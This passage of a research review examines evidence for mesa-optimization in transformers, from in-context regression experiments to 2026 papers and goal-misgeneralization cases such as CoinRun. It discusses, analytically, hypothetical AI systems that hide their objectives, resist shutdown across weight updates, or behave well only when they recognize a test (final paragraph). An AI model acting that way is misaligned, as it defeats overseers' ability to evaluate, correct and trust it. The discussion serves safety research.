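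A test in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* is closer to the red-door example. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of vectors, then gave them regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each y was W times the x before it. The transformers' predictions improved with more examples but remained worse than they should have been. The researchers traced this to the first layer, which pairs every token with the one before it. That pairing was correct in training, but in the regression prompts it also pairs each y with the next x, which is unrelated to that y.

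With n examples, the network therefore has n useful pairs and n − 1 meaningless ones. If it applied least squares to all of them, its predictions would be too small even with unlimited data. The meaningless pairs double the total size of the inputs but on average add nothing to their correlation with the outputs, so the estimate approaches half of W. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar error curve for ordinary least squares applied to the same pairs. In both cases the error rose briefly before falling, which researchers have also observed in language models.

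The shared mistakes are good evidence about which problem the network solves, because a network that succeeded at the new task would not make them. They also show how an objective that was suitable in training can become wrong on new inputs. The only consequence here is a bad estimate of y. The network doesn't try to obtain more examples, influence the experimenters or prevent anyone from correcting it, and its objective gives it no reason to.

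Squared error on a prompt depends only on the examples and the estimate, not on anything that happens after the network produces its output, and each new prompt is a separate problem. Most arguments about dangerous mesa-optimizers concern objectives that depend on future events. For example, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) connects deception and resistance to shutdown with mesa-optimizers whose objectives extend across updates to their own weights. Such a system could benefit later from hiding its objective now, but a regression network could not.

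In the regression experiments, a trained layer takes gradient steps when applied repeatedly. This is evidence that ordinary training can produce an optimization algorithm inside a network, which someone might doubt because such an algorithm seems too complex or too inefficient. But this algorithm is very simple, and linear attention is already close to a gradient step, so training has little to add. The result is much weaker evidence about how likely training is to produce an algorithm that plans.

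### How recent work uses the claim

Papers from 2026 still use the claim, but some of their arguments depend on it much more than others. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues argue that alignment should rely on monitoring and sanctions around AI agents as well as on training. They present mesa-optimization as a structural problem and cite the paper on regression for exploring whether it is mathematically possible. That fairly describes what designed weights can show.

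Hubinger and colleagues gave the main reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers. A search algorithm can be a compact way to produce complex behavior, it can adapt to varied environments, and it helps with tasks that require planning. The regression experiments offer some support for the idea that variety favors general methods, because transformers went from memorizing rules to handling new ones when the pool of training rules was larger. However, a general method need not involve search, since a closed-form formula also works for every rule.

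*RAPO* (2026), on training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, relies on the theory more directly. Its mathematical illustration represents a prompt as an average of one harmful concept and several harmless ones, and each reasoning step as a token containing a concept and a safety label (1 for refusal, 0 otherwise). Refusal then resembles a regression problem in which the model learns in context to approximate an ideal safety classifier. The analysis can suggest why requests that hide a harmful goal among many harmless details need more reasoning. But it applies to an idealized transformer, and the regression experiments provide no evidence that a real reasoning model updates a safety classifier by gradient descent.

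*Context Collapse* (2026) introduces in-context learning as an ability of large language models, then lists gradient descent as one of several theoretical perspectives on it, next to Bayesian inference. The results it cites for the gradient descent perspective come from linear regression. The paper describes most of these results accurately, but a reader could easily conclude that researchers have observed the same mechanism in language models. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) goes further and treats an algebraic identity as confirmation that in-context learning is gradient descent.

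Other writers explain the risk without the regression results. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces mesa-optimizers as models that search for a good answer, for example by planning, instead of memorizing one for each situation. It holds that this can happen in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one trained to predict the next word. It considers this a concern because the model's objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. This argument would not be affected if every regression transformer used a closed-form solution.

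### What behavior can establish about safety

Some researchers would accept a transformer's behavior as sufficient evidence of which algorithm it runs. In a comment on the regression papers, abhayesian argues that transformers implement something close to gradient descent because their predictions are so good. The comment cites an experiment in which Garg and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to learn small neural networks from examples. The transformers performed about as well as a small network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent, and simple rules such as averaging the nearest examples could not explain that performance.

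The experiment is good evidence that the transformers learned a general method, but poor evidence that the method is gradient descent, since fitting 5,000 steps into 12 layers would require more than 400 steps per layer. In another comment, abhayesian doubts that results from shallow linear networks apply to language models such as GPT-4.

Behavior is much better evidence about what a system will do than about how it works internally. Pierucci and colleagues review several experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers trained agents on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests,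 and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When researchers reversed the ratio, the agents collected every key, although they could use only half of them.

We can tell that these agents would be unsuitable for collecting coins or opening chests without finding a search algorithm in them. An agent that had only learned to move right would fail in the same way as one that planned a route to the end of the level, so a developer would have the same reason not to release either.

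Hubinger and colleagues allow for this view. They distinguish the objective a system appears to pursue, its behavioral objective, from the one it uses internally. In a footnote, they say they are ultimately concerned about a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that. If search isn't necessary, showing that a model contains no optimizer would not show that it is safe.

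Behavioral evidence is weaker when the situations that matter differ from those that developers can test. If the mazes have only red doors, developers can't tell from an agent's behavior whether it is looking for doors or for red things. Testers can add blue doors, but only if they think of the possibility. An agent that can recognize tests is a harder problem, because it might behave well in every maze that testers build and differently elsewhere. To predict this, developers would need to know which internal quantities determine its choices, and whether any of them represents being tested.
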